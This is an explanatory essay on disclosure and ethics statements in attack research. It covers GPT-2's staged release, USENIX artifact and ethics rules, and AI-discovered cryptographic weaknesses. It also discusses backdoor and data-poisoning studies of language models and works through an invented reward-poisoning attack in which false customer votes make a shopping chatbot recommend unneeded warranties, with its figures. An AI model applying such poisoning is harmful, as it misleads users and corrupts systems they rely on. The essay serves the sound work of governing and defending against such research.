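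Researchers can also release the defence before the attack. A training library could include the check for rewards outside the possible range and the protected log of an agent's actions without describing the attacks they guard against. This doesn't work for the test that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues designed, because the same program also produces the attack. They could have released a version that displays only the margin, ε, but anyone able to write the program from the paper would still get the false rewards.

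Authors can also demonstrate an attack with a harmless goal. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that produced only gibberish, so they could count the documents an attacker needs without creating a dangerous model. Their count may not apply to other goals, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training could make harmful behaviour harder to plant than gibberish. Researchers who want to know whether poisoning can undo safety training have to test it directly, and can then delete the model or restrict access to it.

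### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known attempt at a partial release in AI was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce convincing fake news, product reviews and public comments. It chose to release the model in stages, which it called "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

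Two master's students at Brown University then built their own version of GPT-2 and published it. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make partial release pointless. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also thought OpenAI's delay was too long, since software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a vulnerability.

The students showed that people with their skills and resources could reproduce the weights. The delay still had some effect, because many people who could have run the finished model couldn't have trained one, but that effect lasted only until somebody capable of training a copy chose to share it. A company that holds back a model therefore depends on every group that could rebuild it also choosing not to release it.

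Gokaslan's comparison with software is weaker. A month's delay makes sense for a software flaw because the vendor uses the time to write a patch. Nobody was going to fix people's inability to recognise machine-written text, so neither a one-month nor a six-month delay had an obvious justification. OpenAI could use the time to watch how people used the smaller versions, but it couldn't name a date by which the danger would be gone.

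Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later released a similar model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. Either view can support publication, but readers should notice when an author reverses the reason for a conclusion without changing the conclusion.

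The team behind the fake-news generator Grover published the code but at first required researchers to email a request for the larger versions of the model. Several months later, the team made those versions public too.

### Conferences that require sharing

An author who holds back attack code may break a conference's rules. For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX required authors to provide their artifacts (the code, data and other material behind a paper) when they submitted the paper. Authors who left something out had to explain why in an appendix. Acceptable reasons included licensing restrictions, possible harm to the people studied, and the need to prevent misuse of an attack "before defenses are deployed".

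Reviewers decided whether the reason for withholding material was good enough. If they rejected it, the authors had to submit the material or lose the paper, according to the USENIX call for artifacts. Authors could put sensitive material in a repository where they approved each request for access, but they had to publish everything else or lose their acceptance. For example, someone with an attack on a chatbot's voting system could have restricted access to the script that submits false votes while publishing the simulation and the analysis.

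USENIX's shorter page, *Ethics and open science policy*, lists immediate rejection as the penalty for not sharing but omits the exceptions. An author who read only that page might release a dangerous tool to avoid rejection when the full rules would have allowed restricted access.

The 2026 exception for attacks also fit reward poisoning poorly. It applied until defenders had put protections in place, which may never happen for an attack on a general learning rule. The listed reasons were examples, so authors could have argued for a different one, but they would not have known whether reviewers would accept it.

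USENIX's clearer rules for 2027 give "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping artifacts private, with no condition about defences. Authors should still submit the private material for review if they can and state which parts they will not release. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see this material, and they must keep it confidential. Reviewers can then check that an attack works without the code becoming public. This relies on the discretion of reviewers, some of whom may work on similar attacks, but it is much safer than a public release and more convincing than asking reviewers to trust the authors.

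USENIX also lets authors ask to delay the paper itself. Final versions from the first 2027 submission round are due on 14 January, and an embargo can last until the symposium opens on 11 August. That would give a company almost seven months to make repairs, much longer than the 45 to 90 days that Financial Cryptography recommends.

Other conferences put less emphasis on compulsory sharing. The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy lets authors choose which of three artifact badges to seek, including one for public availability.

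The 2026 USENIX ethics guidelines say that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish at all. A rule that requires sharing can make this more likely, because an author who thinks the code is too dangerous to release may not submit the paper. The exceptions to such a rule therefore matter to defenders as well as authors, since without them a useful warning might never be published.

### Three disclosures about cryptography

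In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced these choices because their AI models had begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which has far more users than any reinforcement learning method. The companies released some results in full and almost nothing about others.

| Finding | Who heard first | What became public | Systems in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | The method and demonstration code | None, because HAWK was not in use |
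| Attack on structured lattices, November | Several outside cryptographers | The mathematical results | None at present, because the attack needs too much computation |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December | The US government | That they exist, and which new standards they don't affect | Unnamed; the companies report no immediate threat |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds a large enough one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's attack cut the work needed to break a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published in late July.

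Anthropic's staff could check the HAWK attack by running the demonstration code from start to finish and seeing that it worked. They couldn't test a second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, in this way, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Publishing both attacks in full put no users at risk because nobody relied on HAWK or the weakened cipher. Anthropic also said that academics, governments and companies would need to work out together what researchers should do when an AI model finds a flaw with immediate real-world effects.

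The November results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that researchers launched the group amid online speculation that AI had broken encryption. On the day Anthropic published, CIRG explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the new standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The group advised everyone to keep moving to those standards. Without that advice, some readers could have responded to the news by waiting, and so kept older systems that a quantum computer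 could break far more easily.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They urged everyone to adopt the new cryptographic standards faster because those rely on different mathematics.

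Withholding the method makes sense here because most defenders don't need it. A bank has to replace its old encryption with the new standards whether or not it knows how the attack works. A hostile government with its own mathematicians could do much more with the details.

The secrecy still has drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards or explained whether the flaws break or only weaken them. Without these details, people online feared that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Organisations that can't replace everything at once also have no way to decide what to replace first.

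### Caution about disclosure and limits on research

The companies supported their position by citing Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes responsible disclosure as essential when a result could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to respond. But Goldwasser opposes slowing legitimate research, because cryptography has become strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued investment in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

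VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US government asked AI companies to pause this line of work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies did so. The risk of theft is a serious objection to Goldwasser's view, since a laboratory can't leak a discovery that nobody has made. But other countries may make the discovery anyway, and a pause would then leave defenders knowing less than their attackers.

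Goldwasser's argument supports the companies' decision to withhold their methods for now, but it does much less to justify permanent secrecy, because the open scrutiny and independent review she values require other people to see the work eventually. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If those safeguards also block honest cryptographers, they will slow the outside research Goldwasser wants to protect, while the companies' own staff can continue theirs.

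The same reasoning can guide researchers who publish reward poisoning papers. A company can limit how much one account's votes count without seeing the script that submits false votes, so researchers can keep the script private with little harm to the company. But a developer checking whether a particular environment resists attack has to run the test that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues published, so withholding the method would take away the defence.

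### Publication review inside companies

Researchers employed by a company usually need its permission to publish, and the company may own the system they attack. The Partnership on AI describes review processes that range from a checklist for the individual researcher to several rounds of approval by different groups. It recommends a quick way to identify low-risk papers, because a slow process delays harmless work and gives researchers a reason to avoid review. For example, a theorem about a five-position corridor should get a faster review than an attack on the company's own chatbot.

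Reviewers inside a company face pressure both to publish and to withhold. Publishing helps researchers' careers and the company's reputation, and it can win customers if others build on what the company releases. Secrecy protects a lead over competitors, and an anxious manager may find it easier to block a safe paper than to defend its release. The Partnership on AI warns that a company could present an overly restrictive policy as responsible when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. Thinking Machines Lab's grant terms require written approval before publication, which could be used for responsible review or to protect intellectual property.

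Companies have legitimate reasons for controlling what their staff publish. A company can see which of its products share a weakness, while an individual researcher may know of only one. A detailed explanation of why a paper is dangerous can reveal what the company wants to withhold. Holding back can also do harm, since a competitor can use the delay to launch a similar system without safeguards. A company that paid for the research may reasonably want to use the results before its rivals do, as long as it doesn't call this a safety measure.

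### Telling caution from self-interest

Outsiders can check whether a company withholds only what the stated danger requires, even though they can't observe its motives, which may be mixed. If the danger is the attack code, the company can still report that the attack succeeded and roughly how many false votes it took. A company that suppresses the whole result is also hiding that its product failed, and the risk from the code doesn't explain that.

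A company that publishes flaws in its competitors' models but keeps similar flaws in its own secret is probably protecting its reputation. It may have an innocent reason if the competitors have already fixed their flaws and it hasn't, so an outsider should compare flaws at the same stage of repair.

By these standards, the cryptography disclosures look more like caution than commercial secrecy. Anthropic published its attacks when no system in use was at risk and withheld its methods when some systems might be. Both companies are also moving up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that suggests they believe the danger is real. But they have given no date or condition for releasing the methods. The announcement also advertises how capable their unreleased models are and includes an argument against restricting the research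 they want to do.

An independent examination would settle more questions than another statement from the companies. CIRG carried out one for the lattice results, and has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A company that finds false votes in its own training data could similarly let a few outside researchers inspect the attack in confidence and publish their own assessment of how serious it is. The company could still keep the exact settings of its vote filter secret.

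## Writing and reviewing the ethics statement

Readers and reviewers of an attack paper can't tell whom the researchers warned, what they withheld or which risks they considered unless the researchers write it down. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, interviewed a security researcher who thought reviewers could judge only whether authors had addressed the ethical issues in writing, not whether they had behaved ethically.

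### What conferences require

NeurIPS required a free-form statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. In 2025, ICML required an impact statement but let authors with nothing particular to discuss use a stock sentence, which Yang and colleagues used in their attack paper. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, encouraged but did not require a statement that year.

Security conferences became stricter about ethics partly because of an experiment that closely resembled data poisoning. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code to the Linux operating system to test whether its maintainers would catch it, without asking for their consent. When reviewers told the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, the board decided that the project did not involve human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted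 the paper for its 2021 conference, but the researchers withdrew it after a public controversy. Casting false votes on a live chatbot to see whether the company notices is much the same experiment.

USENIX made an ethics section compulsory for its 2025 security symposium. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers about such rules. They report that the requirement surprised many authors, and that USENIX rejected more than 20 percent of submissions in the first round, mainly for lacking the section.

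For 2026, USENIX set out what the section must contain. In up to one page, authors had to do four things:

- list everyone the research or its publication might affect
- explain the possible effects on each of them, including violations of rights that cause no visible damage
- describe what they did to reduce the harm, and what harm remained
- justify the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it

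Authors could use a different method if they justified it. USENIX also required the published paper to include the analysis, so both readers and reviewers could see it.

Attack papers need to separately justify doing the research and publishing it. A published method could harm many people even if testing it on a private copy of a model harmed nobody.

The table compares the rules at several conferences.

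| Conference | Who has to write a statement | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Everyone | Positive and negative outcomes |
| USENIX 2025 | Everyone | Ethics of the research, with optional detailed guidelines |
| USENIX 2026 | Everyone | Stakeholders, effects, precautions and both decisions |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Authors whose work raises ethical concerns | Risks and benefits, and steps to reduce harm |
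| ACM ASIACCS 2027 | Authors whose work may raise ethical concerns | The concerns and how the authors dealt with them |
| USENIX 2027 | Nobody, though USENIX strongly encourages it | Ethical considerations and implications |

ACM CCS lists studies of people, user data and real-world vulnerabilities as examples of work that raises concerns, and refers authors to the USENIX 2026 policy for details. An attack on a textbook learning rule fits none of these examples, so its authors may be unsure whether to include an ethics statement. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* tells authors who are in doubt to add one, and ACM ASIACCS's *Call for Papers* gives similar advice for 2027.

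The 2027 USENIX rules make the statement voluntary, but reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper, and USENIX may reject one on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little analysis and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. It recommends its 2026 guidelines as a source of examples. An author with a new attack on a working product should therefore write much the same statement as before.

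### The Menlo Report

The 2026 USENIX guidelines suggest starting from four principles in the 2012 Menlo Report, which adapted older rules for biomedical research to computing. Each principle applies differently to reward poisoning.

- Respect for persons means getting people's informed consent and protecting those who are vulnerable. Researchers who corrupt a live chatbot without telling its users ignore this principle even if nobody comes to harm.
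- Beneficence means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms where possible. Most arguments about whether an attack paper helps attackers or defenders more are of this kind.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly. If a company learns of a weakness from a paper and leaves it unrepaired, its users bear the risk while the researchers gain a publication.
- Respect for law and public interest includes obeying the laws on hacking, fraud and data protection.

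Beneficence and respect for persons can conflict. Suppose the only way researchers could prove that a company's vote filter fails was to give 10,000 users one slightly wrong answer each. The company would then repair a weakness that might have harmed many more people. Beneficence may favour the experiment, while respect for persons counts against it because none of the users agreed to take part. USENIX's 2025 guidelines connect beneficence with ethical theories that judge actions by their results, and respect for persons with theories based on duties and rights. They encourage authors whose analyses reach different conclusions to explain which one they followed and why. In most poisoning research, authors can avoid the conflict by experimenting on a private copy of a model.

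The US Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived and, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, has not replaced it. This hardly affects authors, because conferences set their own rules and USENIX still recommended the report in 2026. A more practical problem is that the report's principles are very general. Hantke and colleagues found that researchers considered the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time. For example, the four principles include no guidance on how long to wait for a company to retrain a model.

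### What authors write in practice

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences in 2024, before any of them required an ethics section. Two researchers independently classified the first 460 papers and compared their results. One person classified each remaining paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total. The team found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers. The other 315 discussed ethics, 270 of them in a separate section.

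Many of the 839 papers that did not discuss ethics contained only theory, proofs or designs for new systems, so there may have been little to discuss. But whether a paper discusses ethics depends heavily on the type of research. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88 percent) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21 percent) of the other 1,038. A reward poisoning paper that uses simulated feedback belongs to the group without human subjects.

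| Topic | Papers, out of 1,154 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 257 |
| Balancing or reducing harm | 159 |
| Confidentiality | 110 |
| Informed consent | 89 |
| Compliance with laws | 56 |
| The Menlo Report, by name | 36 |
| Fairness and equity | 18 |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 11 |

Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers and heard about much more ethical reasoning than they had found in the papers. Several researchers had abandoned ideas because they could find no acceptable way to carry them out, and such projects don't appear in the literature. The team recruited through its own professional network, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Still, some researchers who write thin ethics statements have probably thought about the risks and could write better ones without new work.

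In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) studied 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology. These papers are closer to preference poisoning and cover backdoors, misleading inputs and the recovery of private data from models. The researchers looked for an ethics section in each paper, then checked the other places where authors usually discuss ethics, then searched the text for words such as "ethic".

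A review of 80 papers found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. Authors mentioned possible misuse in 37 percent of the papers, most often in those about backdoors. None of the authors said they had warned a company before publishing.

Some of these researchers may have given a warning without mentioning it in their papers. Most also attacked older, openly available models such as Google's BERT, and nobody could have repaired the copies already in use. But a few papers covered newer commercial models, and even in those Lent and colleagues found no clear account of whether the researchers had told the company.

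Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and say so in the paper. For an openly available model, researchers can at least write to its developers or post a notice where people download it. Lent and colleagues also want authors who withhold code to explain why, and to consider whether to publish the attack at all if the code is too dangerous to release.

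### Finding the stakeholders

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make the list of affected people that USENIX required in 2026. It counts people, groups and institutions as stakeholders if they could influence a system or research project, or if it could affect them. Direct stakeholders, such as annotators or the operators of a service under test, take part in the research or interact with it. Indirect stakeholders, such as people who use the service, feel the consequences later.

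Researchers start work on the ethics statement as soon as they know what they want to study, by listing who builds, runs, uses and depends on systems of that kind. They review the list after choosing their methods, because the method determines how people could be harmed. In a study of false votes, for example, interviewing a company's staff could expose those employees, while attacking the live service could mislead its customers. For each group, the researchers then record the possible effects of the experiments and of publication. If they find a harm they can avoid, they change the plan and repeat these steps, since the new plan may affect different people.

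One of the guide's worked examples is a project that tested the network software inside connected devices for security flaws. Davis and colleagues list the stakeholders as the software's maintainers, the research team, possible attackers, the device makers, their customers and the public. They class attackers as direct stakeholders in the detailed analysis but as indirect ones in the summary. Authors needn't spend long on this distinction, because leaving out a group is a much worse mistake than misclassifying it.

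In an invented example, researchers write a reward poisoning paper about chatbots that some online shops use to answer customers' questions. These chatbots keep learning from customers' votes. The researchers find that a dishonest seller could cast false votes to make such a chatbot recommend an unnecessary warranty whenever a customer asks about repairs. They test the attack only on a private copy of an openly available model, with simulated votes, so the experiments affect nobody outside the team. Publication, however, could affect several groups.

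| Stakeholder | Possible harm from publication | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | Paying for warranties they don't need | More reliable advice, if companies act |
| Honest sellers | Losing sales to a cheat | Fairer competition, if companies act |
| Companies that run the chatbots | Attacks, complaints and repair costs | A chance to repair the weakness |
| Dishonest sellers | Harder fraud, if companies act | A new way to cheat |
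| Other researchers | Little | A realistic attack for testing defences |

Shoppers and honest sellers benefit only if a company acts, and they can't make it act. The table also shows why authors can't simply add up the benefits, since one of them goes to criminals.

Authors can also overlook differences within a group. Lent and colleagues found that 97 percent of the papers they examined covered English, although other researchers have found that models trained on several languages can be easier to attack. In the invented example, 1,200 false votes make up 0.6 percent of 200,000 English votes. If the chatbot had received only 2,000 votes in Icelandic, 12 false ones would make up the same share. Icelandic speakers therefore belong on the list, although it would take an experiment to show whether 12 votes would be enough.

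### A vague statement and a specific one

The authors of the invented paper might write this:

> We report a new weakness in chatbots that learn from user feedback. The attack could be misused, but attackers already know such systems are vulnerable, and we believe raising awareness will help the community build stronger defences. Our findings also suggest possible countermeasures. We followed responsible disclosure practices. We are confident that the benefits of publication outweigh the risks.

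Nothing in this statement is necessarily false, but it would fit almost any attack on any chatbot. A specific version is longer:

> The attacker in this paper is a dishonest seller who wants a shopping chatbot to recommend an unnecessary warranty. The seller needs 40 ordinary customer accounts and has no access to the model or its training data. In our simulation, these accounts cast 1,200 of 200,000 votes, and the share of answers about repairs that recommended the warranty rose from 3 to 71 percent. We used simulated votes and a private copy of an open model, so no customer saw a corrupted answer. Publication could harm shoppers, who may pay for cover they don't need, and honest sellers, who may lose business. Neither group can prevent the attack. On 2 March, we reported it to Larkspur and Tenfold, the two companies we know to train shopping chatbots on customers' votes. Larkspur confirmed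 the weakness and began limiting each account's votes on 20 April. Tenfold has not replied to three messages. We plan to publish on 15 June. We are releasing the simulated votes and the code for our defence. We are withholding the program that chose the false votes, because someone could use it against other chatbots, but reviewers can inspect it in confidence. Our defence counts at most five votes per account. With this limit, the 40 accounts raised the share of answers recommending the warranty to only 9 percent, but an attacker who knew about the limit and used 240 accounts reached 70 percent. The defence therefore forces an attacker to use more accounts but does not stop the attack. Customers of Tenfold, and of any affected company we have not identified, remain at risk. We decided to publish because companies can apply the limit immediately, and because we know of no earlier evidence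 that so few accounts could have this effect.

The description of the attacker lets readers judge who could carry out the attack. The vague version could apply to a company insider with years of access or to a customer with one account. A small business could open forty accounts, and a company can check whether it would notice someone opening that many.

Naming the victims makes clear that the people most at risk are unlikely to read the paper and could do little if they did. Researchers therefore can't rely on general awareness to protect these people and have to explain what the companies will do.

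The dates and company names let a reviewer check the claim of "responsible disclosure." The vague statement would be just as true if the authors had sent one email the night before submission. The specific version shows that the companies have 15 weeks' notice and that one may still be vulnerable. A reviewer might reasonably ask the authors to contact a coordinating body such as CERT/CC before June.

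Publishing this detail would tell dishonest sellers that Tenfold has probably not repaired its chatbot. The authors could name both companies to the reviewers but omit Tenfold's name from the published version until the company acts. Readers would still learn that one of the two companies had not replied. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a paper whose authors had withheld the brands of vulnerable devices for ethical reasons.

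The sentence about the withheld program gives reviewers a reason they can evaluate. They might accept it, or argue that other researchers need the program to find a better defence. Reviewers can't have this discussion if the authors don't mention what they left out.

The vague version tells readers only that countermeasures are possible. The test of the defence adds the most, partly because the result is disappointing. In the original attack, 40 accounts cast 30 votes each. With the limit in place, the attacker needs 240 accounts to cast the same 1,200 votes. If an account costs £2 to set up, the total rises from £80 to £480, which a seller could recover by selling a few dozen warranties.

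Describing the remaining risk and the reasons for publishing lets readers disagree with the decision. Someone could accept every fact in the specific statement and still think the authors should wait for Tenfold.

### Signs of a weak statement

Certain phrases should prompt a reviewer to ask for more information.

| What the authors write | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|
| Only benefits | Who could lose from publication, and how? |
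| "Our work will lead to better defences" | Which defence did you test, and did the attacker know about it? |
| "Attackers already know this" | Where has someone described or used the attack, and what does your paper add? |
| "We followed responsible disclosure" | Whom did you tell, when, and what did they do? |
| "Earlier papers used the same procedure" | What has changed since then? |
| "Our ethics board approved the study" | Did the board consider what others could do with the results? |

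The last two replies are common enough that USENIX addresses both in its 2026 guidelines. It warns that the benefits that once justified an experiment may no longer justify it, because researchers have already learned what they needed from it. It also points out that ethics boards can't be expected to understand security research well. A board that approved the simulation of false votes may have considered only whether the study involved human subjects.

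In 2026, USENIX expected researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they found it, and warned that it might reject a paper if they had not done so before submission and had no convincing reason for the delay. The Financial Cryptography rule is less strict and lets authors submit a paper before disclosing the vulnerability if they explain their plans for disclosure.

Claims that research carries no risk also need checking. Lent and colleagues found them mainly in papers on defences, including one whose authors thought nobody could misuse their method. In another defence paper, the researchers recognised that attackers could study the defence to find a way around it.

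A short statement can adequately cover access, disclosure, defence and the remaining risk. For a theorem about small decision problems, it could read: "The attacker must know every reward and transition in the environment. We did not test any deployed system and know of no organisation to warn. Designers can use the lower threshold to rule out small attacks, but we cannot exclude a more practical attack based on our proof."

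A weak statement isn't proof of bad conduct, so the reviewer should normally ask questions before recommending rejection. At several security conferences, reviewers can flag a paper for a research ethics committee. One or two committee members read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation to the conference chairs, who decide. Authors can often supply missing details about disclosure at this stage, but they can't undo harm to people who unknowingly took part in an experiment.

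Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Davis and colleagues warn that ethics rules could discourage research on attacks while criminals and hostile governments continue without them. They want reviewers to focus on harms to real stakeholders, not "overblown hypothetical ones". A reviewer who thinks a paper is dangerous should therefore be as specific as the authors, and describe who could use the attack, what access they would need and whom they could hurt.

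### Do compulsory statements produce boilerplate?

Many researchers object that compulsory statements encourage authors to write something meaningless. Hantke and colleagues interviewed two junior researchers who had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. A more senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords. A former conference chair said of the USENIX requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". One person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues thought meaningless sections in harmless papers would make readers take all ethics sections less seriously.

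Supporters reply that the researchers who most need to write the section are the least likely to volunteer. One of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect on their work. The effort is small if a harmless paper needs only a sentence or two, and some people expect the copied text to become less common as authors gain experience.

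The available figures partly support both sides. Nearly all the NeurIPS 2020 papers that Albert and colleagues studied had the required statement, but only about half discussed any negative effect. That is still more than the 37 percent of papers in which Lent and colleagues found any mention of misuse. The two studies covered different fields, years and kinds of harm, so the difference is only weak evidence that the requirement helped.

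Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the ethics section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer the four USENIX questions about stakeholders, effects, precautions and decisions, and could use their answers to certify that their paper needs no further discussion. Several interviewees suggested a checklist like NeurIPS's. A checklist makes it harder to forget a topic, but people can tick boxes without thinking, just as they can copy paragraphs into a written statement.

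The case for a compulsory ethics statement is stronger for attack papers than for research in general, because somebody could misuse almost any working attack. A conference could require a statement with every paper whose main contribution is a new or stronger attack. This would spare most other authors the work and avoid the weakness in the ACM CCS rule, which relies on authors to recognise that their own paper raises ethical concerns.

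The conference could also ask more for facts than for reflections. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT wrote much of the first draft of their guide under their supervision, so a statement written with a language model isn't necessarily careless. But researchers have to supply the facts about whom they warned and how their defence performed. An author can honestly reuse a paragraph about the value of awareness, but not the name of the company that received the report, the date it arrived or the result of a test.
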